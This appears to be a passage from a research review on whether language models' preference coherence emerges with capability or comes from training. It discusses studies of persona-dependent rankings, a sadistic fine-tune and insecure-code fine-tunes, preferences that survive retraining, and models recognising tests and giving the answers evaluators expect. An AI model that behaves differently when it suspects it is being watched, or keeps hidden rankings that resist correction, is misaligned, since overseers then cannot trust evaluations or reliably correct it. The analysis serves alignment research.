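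Each model first learned to imitate the answers. Some had no further training, while others were then trained with one or both of two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that earn more reward than the rest. Counting both orders of DPO and GRPO, there are five training routes.

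The researchers counted how often a model's answer matched each group's majority. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of matches with the first and second group,

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often. The second measure, amplification, is how far agreement with a group exceeds that group's share of the training answers. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model matches Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 10, agreement is 0.9 and amplification is 0.2.

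On questions that the training data covered in different words, every model gave the majority opinion more weight than it had in the data. This held even when the researchers counted the probabilities of all the options instead of only the most likely answer. The training route affected the size of the exaggeration more than the base model or the pair of groups did. Models whose training ended in GRPO exaggerated least, and letting the model reason before answering brought the mix of opinions in its answers close to the mix in the data.

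On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models moved in the same direction but less far, so a model trained on Democratic answers to some questions gave more Democratic answers to others. Agreement rose mainly as the first group's share went from 30% to 70%, then levelled off.

This second result is also evidence about structure, even though the study measures content. Training never scored whether the answer to one question fits the answer to another, yet training on some answers shifted the rest to match. Most likely, the base model had already learned from its pretraining text which opinions tend to go together, and post-training selected one of these clusters. If so, the structure may not come from a single stage of training.

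Exaggeration could also remove cycles like the one in the base model that imitates three conflicting writers equally often. If training raises one writer's share above half, the model's more frequent choice matches that writer's on every pair, and the cycle disappears. The survey questions can't confirm this because they don't compare a common set of options with one another. Even if they did, the majority views of a political party might not fit a single ranking.

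Models can even learn preferences from data that never mention them. When the researchers trained smaller models to imitate the opinionated ones on material with no explicit opinion questions, the smaller models acquired the opinions too. Developers often train models on other models' output, so when a preference looks spontaneous in one model, developers may have deliberately trained it into the model it learned from.

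### One model, several rankings

If post-training mostly selects a speaker, a different speaker should rank options differently. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma 3 27B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave the model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, had it choose which one to complete, and fitted a utility function to its choices. They then repeated this with the model playing each of six characters: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a villain, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

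Most pairs of characters had only weakly correlated utilities. The highest correlation, between the mathematician and the strategist, was 0.51. The villain's correlation with the default Assistant was −0.15, so the villain had a slight tendency to prefer what the Assistant ranked lower. Merely adding a character description doesn't explain these differences, because when the researchers told the model "You are a helpful assistant", its utilities had a correlation of 0.975 with those it gave without any description.

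So a statement such as "Gemma prefers writing stories to writing code" describes the character that Gemma plays by default. With a different prompt, the same model can prefer the opposite. This needn't count against coherence, since each character might follow its own ranking consistently. But it does mean that the ranking Mazeika and colleagues measured belongs primarily to the assistant that post-training made the default. Gilg and colleagues make a related point about AI welfare, suggesting that if having interests requires broadly consistent preferences, the characters are better candidates for having interests than the model is.

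The characters do share some internal machinery. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the Assistant's utilities from the model's internal activity. When they applied it while the model played the villain, its predictions correlated with the villain's utilities at 0.24, even though the villain's preferences tend to be opposite to the Assistant's. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's own preferences should have produced a negative correlation. The probe seems to partly track a signal for "good by the standards of whoever is speaking".

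They also tested whether this signal affects choices, which the earlier probes by Mazeika and colleagues couldn't show. They added the probe's direction to the model's activity at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. As the Assistant, Gemma then chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they swapped the signs. For the six characters, the averages were about 95% and 5%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The method had no similar effect in a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, so it's unclear how general the result is.

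These results partly support the idea of a learned procedure that scores options and picks the one with the higher score. In Gemma, something like a common scale seems to guide the choice, while the character determines where each option falls on it. The scale could then make the preferences coherent, with the character supplying their content. But the experiment doesn't show when the scale arose. Pretraining on text by millions of people with different tastes is an obvious candidate, because predicting what someone will choose requires some representation of what they like. However, Gilg and colleagues used models that had already been through post-training, which also improves a model's ability to play a character on request.

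Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that a single underlying agent with preferences of its own plays all the characters, as some views propose. If there were such an agent, probes trained on different characters might all pick up traces of its ranking. Instead, a probe's mistakes leaned towards the preferences of the character it was trained on, and the Assistant influenced them no more than several other characters did. The search covered only seven characters and patterns that a linear probe can detect, so it is decent evidence against the Assistant being the agent behind every character and weaker evidence against a stranger kind of underlying agent.

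### Coherence gained and lost through direct training

Developers can also train preferences into a model deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, with language models as the citizens, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reproduce the assembly's preferences between outcomes. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

This shows that developers can change much of what a model ranks highly with fairly ordinary training. It is weaker evidence about coherence, because a model that disagrees with the assembly on 27% of pairs may be inconsistent or may consistently follow a different ranking. If the assembly's choices fit a ranking, copying them would also make the model more coherent, and the training would have come close to scoring that coherence directly.

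Training can also target coherence more explicitly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested six small assistants, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on decisions that depend on how likely an event is and what is at stake. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated beliefs, and larger models did barely better. Mentioning payoffs also changed the models' beliefs about how likely the event was, though the payoffs had no bearing on that.

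Fine-tuning reduced both problems in every model. After being trained to reason first, three of the larger models misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. These results concern coherence between beliefs and actions, which a model can lack even if it ranks outcomes perfectly. But at the sizes tested, this coherence came with training rather than scale, the opposite of what the emergence claim would suggest for preferences.

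Other kinds of fine-tuning make models less coherent. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, studied versions of GPT-4.1 trained on narrow material, such as code with hidden security flaws. They wrote 175 questions that were clear and either serious or easy to answer, so that ambiguity and indifference couldn't easily excuse contradictory replies. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another language model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. If *p*ₖ is the share of replies in group *k*, incoherence is the entropy

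H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

and e^H is the effective number of positions. Twenty identical replies give one position, and an even split between two gives two.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. The narrow fine-tunes scored between 0.10 and 0.85 higher on H, and an increase of 0.85 multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3. When asked who it was, the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. A model trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. It had learned an association without becoming a consistent character.

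The two least coherent fine-tunes also scored 16 and 20 points lower in school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of their contradictions. It can't explain all of them, because most of the other fine-tunes lost no mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the ordinary models. Adding innocuous data restored two versions trained on politically slanted economics to their original level of coherence, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

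Contradictory replies are different from cyclic preferences, which a model can have even if it gives the same answer every time. But a model that changes identity between conversations is unlikely to have one ranking of anything. The result fits the explanation that an assistant's coherence depends on a steady character, and it shows that training can destroy coherence without scoring it. It would be a little surprising if training could not also create coherence without scoring it.

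### Whether retraining leaves preferences in place

Pierucci and colleagues worry that retraining leaves a model's underlying ranking in place. The citizens' assembly result is some evidence against this, since the model's stated ranking changed a good deal. But their worry concerns highly capable models with well-established rankings, and Llama 3.1 8B was among the less coherent models in the study. The test also used the same kind of stated choice as the training, so it can't rule out that the old ranking still guides behaviour elsewhere.

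The experiments with mixed opinions offer a closer test. The researchers first used imitation training to give 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then tried to make each one neutral. A second round of imitation training on roughly balanced data restored neutrality from every starting point. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. To become neutral under DPO, the most partisan models needed data with a clear majority of answers from the other side. When the training included GRPO, no mixture of answers restored neutrality for some starting points.

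A formula that Christian and colleagues give for fine-tuning with rewards helps explain the difference. Developers usually penalise a model for straying far from its starting point. The ideal result is then

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(*β r*)

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* and *β* sets how much rewards count against staying close to the old model. Suppose a model picks the parrot over the kayak four times in five. If both answers earn the same reward, both probabilities grow by the same factor and the odds stay at 4 to 1. To make the odds even, the kayak's reward must be higher by (ln 4)/*β*. DPO rests on the same mathematics, so balanced comparisons give it no reason to move the model. Imitation contains no such anchor. If half the examples say parrot and half say kayak, the best fit is half and half, wherever the model began.

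GRPO also has trouble with extreme starting points. It learns from differences in reward between answers the model itself produces, so if the model almost never gives the Republican answer, GRPO rarely has anything to reinforce.

Pierucci and colleagues are therefore right that a preference can survive retraining, but this result can be explained without their claim that such preferences depend on general capabilities. The researchers had trained these leanings in on purpose, and the leanings survived because the later training either rewarded both sides equally or had too few opposing answers. Something similar may explain why the difference between love and freedom lasted through tens of thousands of comparisons. People comparing chatbot answers mostly judge how useful the answers are, so their choices may carry little information about whether freedom matters more than love.

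Models that show the same preference in a test can also hold it more or less firmly depending on their training history. Among models that ended up Republican after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage changed 10% of their answers under an intervention called Override, while those that had been Republican from the start changed 2%. Under one method that alters the model's weights, the figures were 36% and 20%. This supports the narrower point that behavioural tests can miss underlying differences between models. However, any agreement score below 0.4 counted as Republican, so the second group may simply have been more Republican before the interventions.

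Gilg and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning can change a model's internal representation of preferences as well as its answers. They trained Qwen 3.5 122B on 1,485 examples to make it sadistic, and its preferences between topics largely reversed, with harmful requests near the top and mathematics at the bottom. The probe for the ordinary Assistant then barely predicted the sadistic model's choices (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadistic model's probe barely predicted the Assistant's (0.05). The training appears to have installed a partly separate preference structure. However, they measured the sadistic model's preferences with a matching character description in the prompt, which may explain part of the result. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, probes did transfer to characters fine-tuned into the weights.

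Training a new ranking into a model may not delete the old one. If a single model can follow the Assistant's ranking, the mathematician's or the villain's depending on its prompt, then retraining the Assistant could change the default ranking while a paragraph of prompt text could still bring out the villain's. This is a more modest worry than the one Pierucci and colleagues describe, in which a hidden ranking guides the model throughout, but tests that address only the Assistant would miss either problem just as easily.

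## How can a trained preference structure be told from an emergent one?

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a developer rewarded, so they tend to guess from what the developer would have wanted. Wang and colleagues reason this way about models that avoided tedious work and favoured questions that called for something like the models' own free writing. Training doesn't obviously reward either preference, so they conclude that both probably emerged. Someone could likewise argue that coherence must be a by-product because no known training target scored it. Such arguments are weaker when a training cause would be easy to miss.

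### The argument from missing causes

In the experiment on tedium, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then did the one it chose. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The three creative tasks included inventing metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. The longer version had twice as many items, for example 160 temperatures instead of 80. For the same amount of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, so they weren't just avoiding long answers. This difference was larger in more capable models.

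Rewards for correct answers could produce the aversion even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Suppose a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time and earns a reward only if the whole list is right. It would earn the reward 45% of the time with 80 temperatures and 20% of the time with 160. Metaphors have no single right answer, so writing more of them carries less risk. A model could therefore learn to keep checkable work short without anyone intending it. Models seldom choose the length of their tasks during training, so they would have to generalize this from similar decisions. This explanation is speculative, but controlling for output length doesn't rule it out.

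The preference for "leisure" could also come from training. When the researchers told models they had free time to write about anything, an automated labeller called 336 of the 400 essays contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common subjects. Raters who liked thoughtful answers or a developer who wanted a reflective character could have encouraged this style, and a model with that style might then favour questions that call for it. The quality of the writing may also matter. A language model wrote the leisure questions, whereas Quora users wrote the others, and the researchers also found that models prefer well-written questions, so some of the apparent preference for leisure could be a preference for better writing.

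Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models to compare. They can therefore say only that they see no training cause, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. How much weaker depends on how likely they were to spot one. Suppose a training cause is initially as likely to exist as not. If researchers would spot an existing cause 90% of the time, finding none lowers its probability from 50% to about 9%. If they would spot it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 44%. Outsiders studying closed models are probably nearer the second case, because they see neither the training data nor the rewards.

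### Capability comes with other differences

Several causes of coherence could be mistaken for emergence. The most obvious is additional post-training, which more capable models usually get. Suppose a developer trains one model on 50,000 rated answers, and its successor on a million rated answers and thousands of long programming tasks. If the successor has fewer preference cycles, the cause could be its greater general ability or its additional training as a consistent assistant.

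Distillation causes the opposite problem. When a small model inherits its coherence from a large one, size looks unimportant. Ajayi and colleagues concede that this makes the causal effect of scale hard to investigate.

Distillation can also hide the fact that a preference came from training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, some small models picked up political opinions from larger ones after training only on the larger models' answers to school mathematics problems. Someone who searched that training data for political opinions would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the opinions had emerged without training.

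Models from one developer also aren't independent data points, since they often share data, methods and staff. The 20 models in Wang and colleagues' study come from ten providers, with four each from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the models were independent, a correlation as strong as the −0.67 between capability and cycles would occur by chance about one time in 800. If each provider's models were effectively one data point, it would occur about one time in 30. The real figure is probably between the two.

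One way to check whether a single model family produced the trend is to leave out each family in turn. When Wang and colleagues did this, the correlation between tedium aversion and capability was weakest without the Gemini models, at 0.49, so it is unlikely that one family produced the trend. But if every developer began training models to reason at length in the same year, and that training caused the trend, the correlation would remain whichever family was left out.

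### Training for consistency outright

Some training rewards consistency. Jhaveri and colleagues expect two kinds of training to make models more coherent. One teaches a model to judge its own reliability, for example by rewarding it for admitting that it doesn't know. The other teaches it to behave the same way when prompts differ only in something irrelevant. They add that training a model to have a particular character, or to keep its persona stable, also pushes it toward coherence.

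Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give an example of the second kind. They record the model's answer to a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. They then add a misleading cue, such as a remark that a maths expert usually picks 5, and train the model to answer as it did before, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. In four of Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion without lowering their scores on MMLU. The experiment isn't evidence that any released model was trained this way.

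If the irrelevant cue were the order of two options, the same method would reduce position bias and so lower the raw count of preference cycles, even though no one had scored a preference. Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model's internal activity to match across the two prompts, which reduced sycophancy by about as much. So even if researchers find a consistent representation inside a model, a developer could have trained it directly.

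A developer could go further and score preference cycles themselves. Pres and colleagues propose a general formula that would cover this, though they don't apply it to preferences. Take three prompts that ask a model to choose between a parrot and a kayak, a kayak and a bicycle, and a parrot and a bicycle. The consistency score is 0 if the choices fit a ranking and −1 if they form a cycle. Training would then maximise

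ordinary training score + λ × average consistency score

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary score has to stay in the formula, because otherwise a model could get full marks by always picking the alphabetically first option.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could provide a reward for training agents to be more coherent. If a developer did this, outsiders could take a high ladder score as a sign that the training had worked, but no longer as evidence that coherence emerges without training.

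### What models have read, and what they recognise

Pretraining text contains a lot about how rational agents should choose, including textbook explanations of why cyclic preferences are irrational and essays predicting that advanced AI systems will have utility functions. A model trained on web text from after February 2025 may also have been trained on *Utility Engineering*, which claims that capable models have coherent preferences. The model could have learned from such text how an advanced AI is supposed to answer questions about its preferences, and a more capable model would imitate those answers better. Pretraining scores only next-token prediction, so it would not have scored the resulting coherence, but the text would still have favoured it. We don't know whether this effect exists or how large it is.

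A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If someone asks whether it would prefer a fall in global poverty or a kayak, it can easily infer that researchers will judge the answer, and give the one expected of a decent assistant. These answers would form a coherent ranking that might disappear in ordinary use. If more capable models recognise tests more often, coherence would appear to rise with capability.

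Wang and colleagues consider test recognition a smaller threat to their study than to many others, because the models had to work on whatever they picked and the "right" choice was far from obvious. That seems reasonable for a choice between 80 temperatures and 160. It's a weaker defence of questionnaires about poverty and kayaks, where one answer often looks much better than the other. Researchers could disguise those choices as ordinary work, such as editing a newsletter that has room for only one of two appeals. If the disguised choices gave the same ranking, test recognition would be a poor explanation for it.

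### Giving a base model a fair test

A base model and the assistant built from it share the same pretraining data and size, so comparing them isolates the effect of post-training. If the base model's preferences are already coherent, post-training isn't needed to produce coherence. If only the assistant's are coherent, post-training produced the coherence, but the comparison alone can't show whether training rewarded consistency directly or coherence was a by-product of learning to be helpful.

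However, a base model may seem to lack preferences simply because it hasn't learned the answer format. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, three base models picked the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The paper concludes that these answers can't count as value preferences, because the models hadn't learned to reply with the number of an option. A study that treated such answers as choices would find very little preference before post-training and a lot after it, even if post-training had taught the model only how to answer in the required format.

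One way around this is to look at probabilities instead of choices. Suppose a base model gives the first option a probability of 97% when that option is the parrot and 95% when it is the kayak. The model picks the first option both times, but correcting for position bias leaves a 57% preference for the parrot. A difference this small may reflect the wording more than the outcome, so researchers would need to check that it holds across many phrasings.

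Another solution is to teach the base model the format with questions unrelated to preferences, such as which of two numbers is larger. If its choices between outcomes then fit a ranking, the ranking probably existed before this training. Researchers should generate the questions with a simple program, because another language model might pass on its own preferences. They should also train the assistant on the same questions to keep the comparison fair.

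A separate comprehension test helps to interpret a low score. The base model in the ladder study scored far below its post-trained counterpart, but Ajayi and colleagues lacked the hardware to test how well the base model ordered the rungs of a single ladder. Its low score could therefore reflect incoherent preferences or a failure to tell the rungs apart.

Base models may also be influenced by other models' training. Pres and colleagues note that leading developers are turning to synthetic data, much of which comes from other models. If a base model is pretrained on millions of answers by a coherent assistant, it may learn the assistant's ranking. Older base models, trained on text from before chatbots were common, would provide a cleaner comparison, but they are less capable.

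### Following a model through training

Testing a series of checkpoints can show when coherence appears, and whether different parts of it appear at different times. Berg and Kaiser (2026), whose results Jhaveri and colleagues summarise, did something similar for a different property. They added a hidden signal of good or bad to models' internal activity and measured whether it changed later choices. In OLMo-2 32B, the signal hardly affected the base model's choices and began to affect them during DPO, which drew on an internal representation of good and bad that had existed since pretraining.

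Preference coherence could come from both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining might give a model a scale for how good things are, and post-training might teach it to choose by that scale. Researchers who studied only the model's finished answers would then attribute the coherence entirely to post-training, while those who used only internal probes would attribute it entirely to pretraining. Measuring both choices and internal activity at each training checkpoint can reveal that both stages contributed.

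The timing of a change doesn't identify its cause on its own. If preference cycles become rarer halfway through DPO, the reason could be the comparisons in the data, a steadier persona or the model learning the answer format. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to alter the training and see whether the drop still occurs.

### Changing the training

In one such experiment, researchers could train two models from the same random starting point, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with discussions of AI preferences and decision theory replaced by an equal amount of other writing. If both models' preferences turned out equally coherent, those discussions weren't necessary for that coherence.

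The filter would never catch everything, since people also reason about consistent choice in restaurant reviews and advice columns. If the second model were less coherent, the researchers would have to check that it wasn't simply worse at reasoning. Training two models from scratch is affordable only at small sizes, and a small model may have too little coherence for a drop to be measurable.

Changing post-training takes less compute than changing pretraining. Researchers could train copies of one base model with the same examples and rewards, varying only λ, the weight on the consistency reward. If coherence rises with λ, direct consistency training can produce it. If the copy with λ set to 0 also becomes coherent, the consistency reward wasn't necessary.

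However, setting λ to 0 doesn't remove indirect pressure. The raters may approve answers that already fit a ranking, as the prices do in the example of the coach, the train and the plane. A stricter version would make the approved answers contradict one another, ranking the parrot above the kayak, the kayak above the bicycle and the bicycle above the parrot. If a model trained on hundreds of such cycles still ranked a separate set of outcomes consistently, it would be hard to argue that the raters' approval had taught it to do so.

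These experiments can establish what is sufficient or necessary to produce a preference structure in models that researchers train themselves. Determining whether the same cause operated in a commercial model requires the developer's records or something close to them.

### Changing the questions

Researchers can learn something even from a finished model by asking it to compare outcomes that nobody has written about. For example, they might ask whether it prefers that 1,000 people recover from tarrow fever, an invented illness that causes a week of blindness, or that someone receives a velk, an invented bird that repeats melodies. If the model ranks hundreds of such outcomes consistently, it can't be recalling a ranking of the same outcomes from its training text.

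A model that ranks invented outcomes could still be applying familiar principles, such as that blindness is bad and that helping 1,000 people is better than helping one. Researchers could remove the familiar features and ask whether the model prefers a velk or a dornet, without describing either. But the model would have no reason to prefer one, and even a coherent agent could be indifferent. Invented outcomes are therefore good for telling memorised rankings from general ones, but they can't show by themselves whether a general ranking was trained. A developer could train a model to count the people helped, and the model would apply that rule to an invented disease such as tarrow fever as readily as to malaria.

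A last approach is to compare models that understand the options equally well but differ in general capability. The ladder study offers a rough example. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GLM-4.5 Hybrid both picked the better of two rungs on the same ladder about 99% of the time, yet GLM's curves passed the strict test almost twice as often. So a model can recognise which rung is better without choosing consistently between the rungs and other outcomes.

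However, the measure is too easy to settle the matter. Ajayi and colleagues report it for 15 configurations, 14 of which scored above 94%, so it can barely distinguish good comprehension from excellent comprehension. A harder test might include questions about how many people each outcome affects and for how long.

If the link between capability and coherence vanished among models with equal comprehension, more capable models would probably be more coherent because they understand text better. Their coherence could still count as emergent under the definition used here, since it would be a by-product of learning to understand text. But it would be less mysterious, and there would be less reason to suspect that a separate set of goals produced it.

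### A worked example

Suppose researchers train a small and a large base model on the same text, then give both the same post-training. They correct for position bias and count how often three choices form a cycle. All the figures below are invented.

| | Small model | Large model | Fall with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Post-trained | 15% | 1% | 14 points |
| Fall with post-training | 5 points | 11 points | 6 points more in the large model |

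The base models show a fall of 8 points before any post-training, so post-training can't be the source of that part. The finished models show a fall of 14 points, and the extra 6 come from combining the larger size with post-training. Someone who tested only the finished models might credit all 14 points to size.

The table doesn't show that the 8 points are emergent and the 6 points are trained. The pretraining text may have favoured consistency, which could account for some of the 8 points. Post-training may have reduced cycles without scoring them, for example by giving the large model a steadier persona than the small one could maintain. In that case, the 6 points would be emergent too. The researchers gave both models the same post-training. If the large model had received more, as usually happens with commercial models, the 6 points could reflect the extra training.

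The figure also depends on how the researchers count. Suppose each model has a fixed ranking and makes independent errors. Cycle rates of 20%, 12%, 15% and 1% then mean that the models follow their rankings about 72%, 86%, 82% and 99% of the time. If the researchers asked each question 11 times and used the majority answer, the cycle rates would be about 5.1%, 0.2%, 0.8% and zero. Greater size would then lower the cycle rate by about 5 points in the base models and by less than 1 point after post-training, so the extra effect of 6 points would become about −4 with the same models. A conclusion about how size and post-training interact should therefore hold on more than one measure.

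Chance adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 independent sets of three outcomes per model, the 95% interval around the 6 points would run from about 2 to 10. That interval doesn't include variation between training runs, and a new random seed could easily change the four models.

### Which origin each result would favour

No single study design controls for every confound, so the best evidence would come from several designs whose results point to the same origin. The table lists possible results, the origin each would support and the main reason to doubt that inference.

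| Result | Origin it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Base models are nearly as coherent as their assistants, and larger ones are more coherent | By-product of pretraining | The pretraining text may include answers from coherent assistants |
| A base model answers factual questions in the same format correctly, but its preferences form many cycles until post-training | Post-training, whether or not it scored consistency | The base model may be imitating several speakers, each with a coherent ranking |
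| Preferences and factual answers become consistent at the same checkpoint | Learning the answer format | Both may depend on some other skill that appeared at that point |
| Coherence appears only when consistency counts towards the reward | Direct consistency training | Other models may become coherent in a different way |
| Coherence appears even when the approved answers contradict one another | By-product of pretraining or of general post-training | The model may have ignored the approved answers |
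| A small model is coherent after distillation, but not when trained on its own | Copying from the larger model | The distilled model may also have had better training data |
| Coherence falls when text about AI preferences and decision theory is removed | Imitating that text | The model may have lost general reasoning ability |
| Coherence is high for familiar outcomes and low for invented ones | Rankings learned from human writing | Invented outcomes may be harder to understand |
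| The trend with capability disappears among models with equal comprehension | Better comprehension | The comprehension test may itself measure general capability |
| Coherence disappears when the choice is disguised as ordinary work | Recognising a test | The disguised task may give the model other reasons to choose |
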